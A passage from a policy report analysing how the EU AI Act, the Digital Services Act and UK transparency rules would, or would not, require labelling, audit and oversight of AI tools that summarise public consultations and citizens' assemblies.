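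A visible label is compulsory only for text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission does not treat an organisation's internal documents as published, so a summary that officials write for a minister needs no label, even if the minister reads nothing else. Statements shown to a small, closed group don't count as published either, so the drafts in a Habermas Machine session would probably be exempt.

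The other gap is the exemption for human review. A published summary needs no label if people have reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Under the European Commission's standard, reviewers must know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. A quick approval or a grammar check does not qualify, and the exemption lapses if an AI substantially rewrites the text afterwards. But a summary that leaves out every objection could still pass, because a fact-check tests whether each sentence is true.

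Even with a label, readers would learn only that an AI wrote or altered the text, not which model it was, what instructions it had or what it left out. Disclosing a chatbot's aim and instructions has made it less persuasive, but Article 50 doesn't require that disclosure.

The act's stricter rules require makers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks, test for bias and keep technical documentation, which would help an auditor a great deal. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include AI systems intended to influence elections, referendums or how individuals vote. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that ordinary writing tools fall outside this category because influencing votes is not their stated purpose.

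The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) support their reading. A system must be "directed towards electoral influence", so one that sways voters only incidentally doesn't qualify. The examples in the Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* include a chatbot that a political party uses to win support for a policy, but no consultation tool or assembly facilitator. An AI system that helps an arbitrator apply the law to a contract dispute would be high-risk because the ruling binds the parties, but one that drafts a citizens' assembly's advice on national housing policy probably would not be.

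In *Intentionality Unlocked*, the European Partnership for Democracy welcomes the draft guidelines as broader than expected, but asks for clearer rules on general-purpose chatbots and on recommendation systems tuned to promote or suppress electoral content. It expects the final version by the end of 2026. The high-risk rules will not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For systems meant for public authorities, the date is 2 August 2030, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

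The AI Act also requires companies that make general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them, but Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether the companies must check if a model nudges opinions in one direction. Companies with the largest models must also assess "systemic risks", a category that covers illegal or discriminatory content and disinformation at scale. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that a slight lean in rewritten text would qualify.

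The Digital Services Act seems more promising. Article 34 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to civic discourse and elections, and other provisions require them to undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. But Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that courts would treat slanted rewriting as a systemic risk without proof that it changes opinions. They also doubt that the EU will enforce the law firmly, because large technology companies are resisting it.

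A consultation website or an assembly's software has far fewer than 45 million users, so these duties would not apply to it. The research access would be the most valuable part to copy, since outsiders need data from many forums to detect steering by comparison.

National authorities enforce most of Article 50, but the European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible when EU institutions run the systems, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. If the Commission put an AI facilitator in one of its citizens' panels, a separate body would check whether the Commission had told members they were dealing with an AI, but that body would have no reason under Article 50 to check whether the facilitator was fair.

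### What the UK requires

The UK has no AI Act, but the government requires many central bodies to publish records of the algorithms they use. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) sets out plans to finish publishing these records, extend the scheme to more public bodies and assess whether the records achieve their purpose. The requirement is government policy, not statute, so the public has little means of enforcing it.

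The record that DSIT published for Consult in May 2025 contains far more than an EU label would, including the names of the team and the model, each step of the analysis, and results from early tests. One step rewords theme names that imply a position to make them neutral. A theme such as "this will ruin small shops" might become "effects on small shops", with the reply's support or opposition stored separately. Someone who saw only the list of themes could not tell which side had raised the point. Without the record, few people would know to ask whether themes had been reworded.

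Such a description can quickly go out of date. The same record describes Consult as in early development with a few test users and lists no later update, although officials have used the tool on the water review. According to the record, Consult has no appeals process because it makes no decisions, and complaints go to the department running each consultation. DSIT mentions unresolved legal questions about how to use AI while ensuring that officials properly read and consider every response.

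Since a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent, English courts have expected public bodies to take the results of a consultation conscientiously into account. This rule may be a consultation respondent's best legal argument, because the government's consultation principles date from 2018 and don't mention AI. If a summary for ministers left out a trade union's main objection, the union could ask a court to review the decision. But it would first have to discover the omission, and ministers often read a different summary from the one the public sees.
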